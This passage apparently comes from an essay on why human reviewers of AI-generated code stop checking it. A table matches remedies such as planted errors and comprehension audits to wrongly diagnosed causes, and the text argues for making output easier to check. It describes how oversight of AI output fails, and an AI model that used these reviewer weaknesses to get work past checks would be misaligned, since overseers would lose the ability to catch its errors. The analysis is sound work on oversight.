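| Breaks and rotation | The reviewer doesn't know the programming language | They come back rested and miss the same errors |
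| Planted errors | There is too much to review | They have even more to read and a poor score they can't improve |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | There is too much to review | Each review takes longer and the queue grows |
| Comprehension audits | The reviewer had good reason to check less | They study harmless code in order to be able to explain it |

Making output easier to check is the safest choice when the cause is unclear. It saves time for an overloaded reviewer, reduces the effort required of an unmotivated one, and makes more reviews worthwhile for someone who was skipping them for good reason. It does little to help a reviewer whose mind is wandering, or one who would never think to enter the same code twice.

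Planting errors is especially risky if managers treat overload as laziness. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many planted threats they catch. If a software company did the same with overworked developers, it would give them a reason to object to every change, because objecting takes less time than reading the change and catches every planted error.
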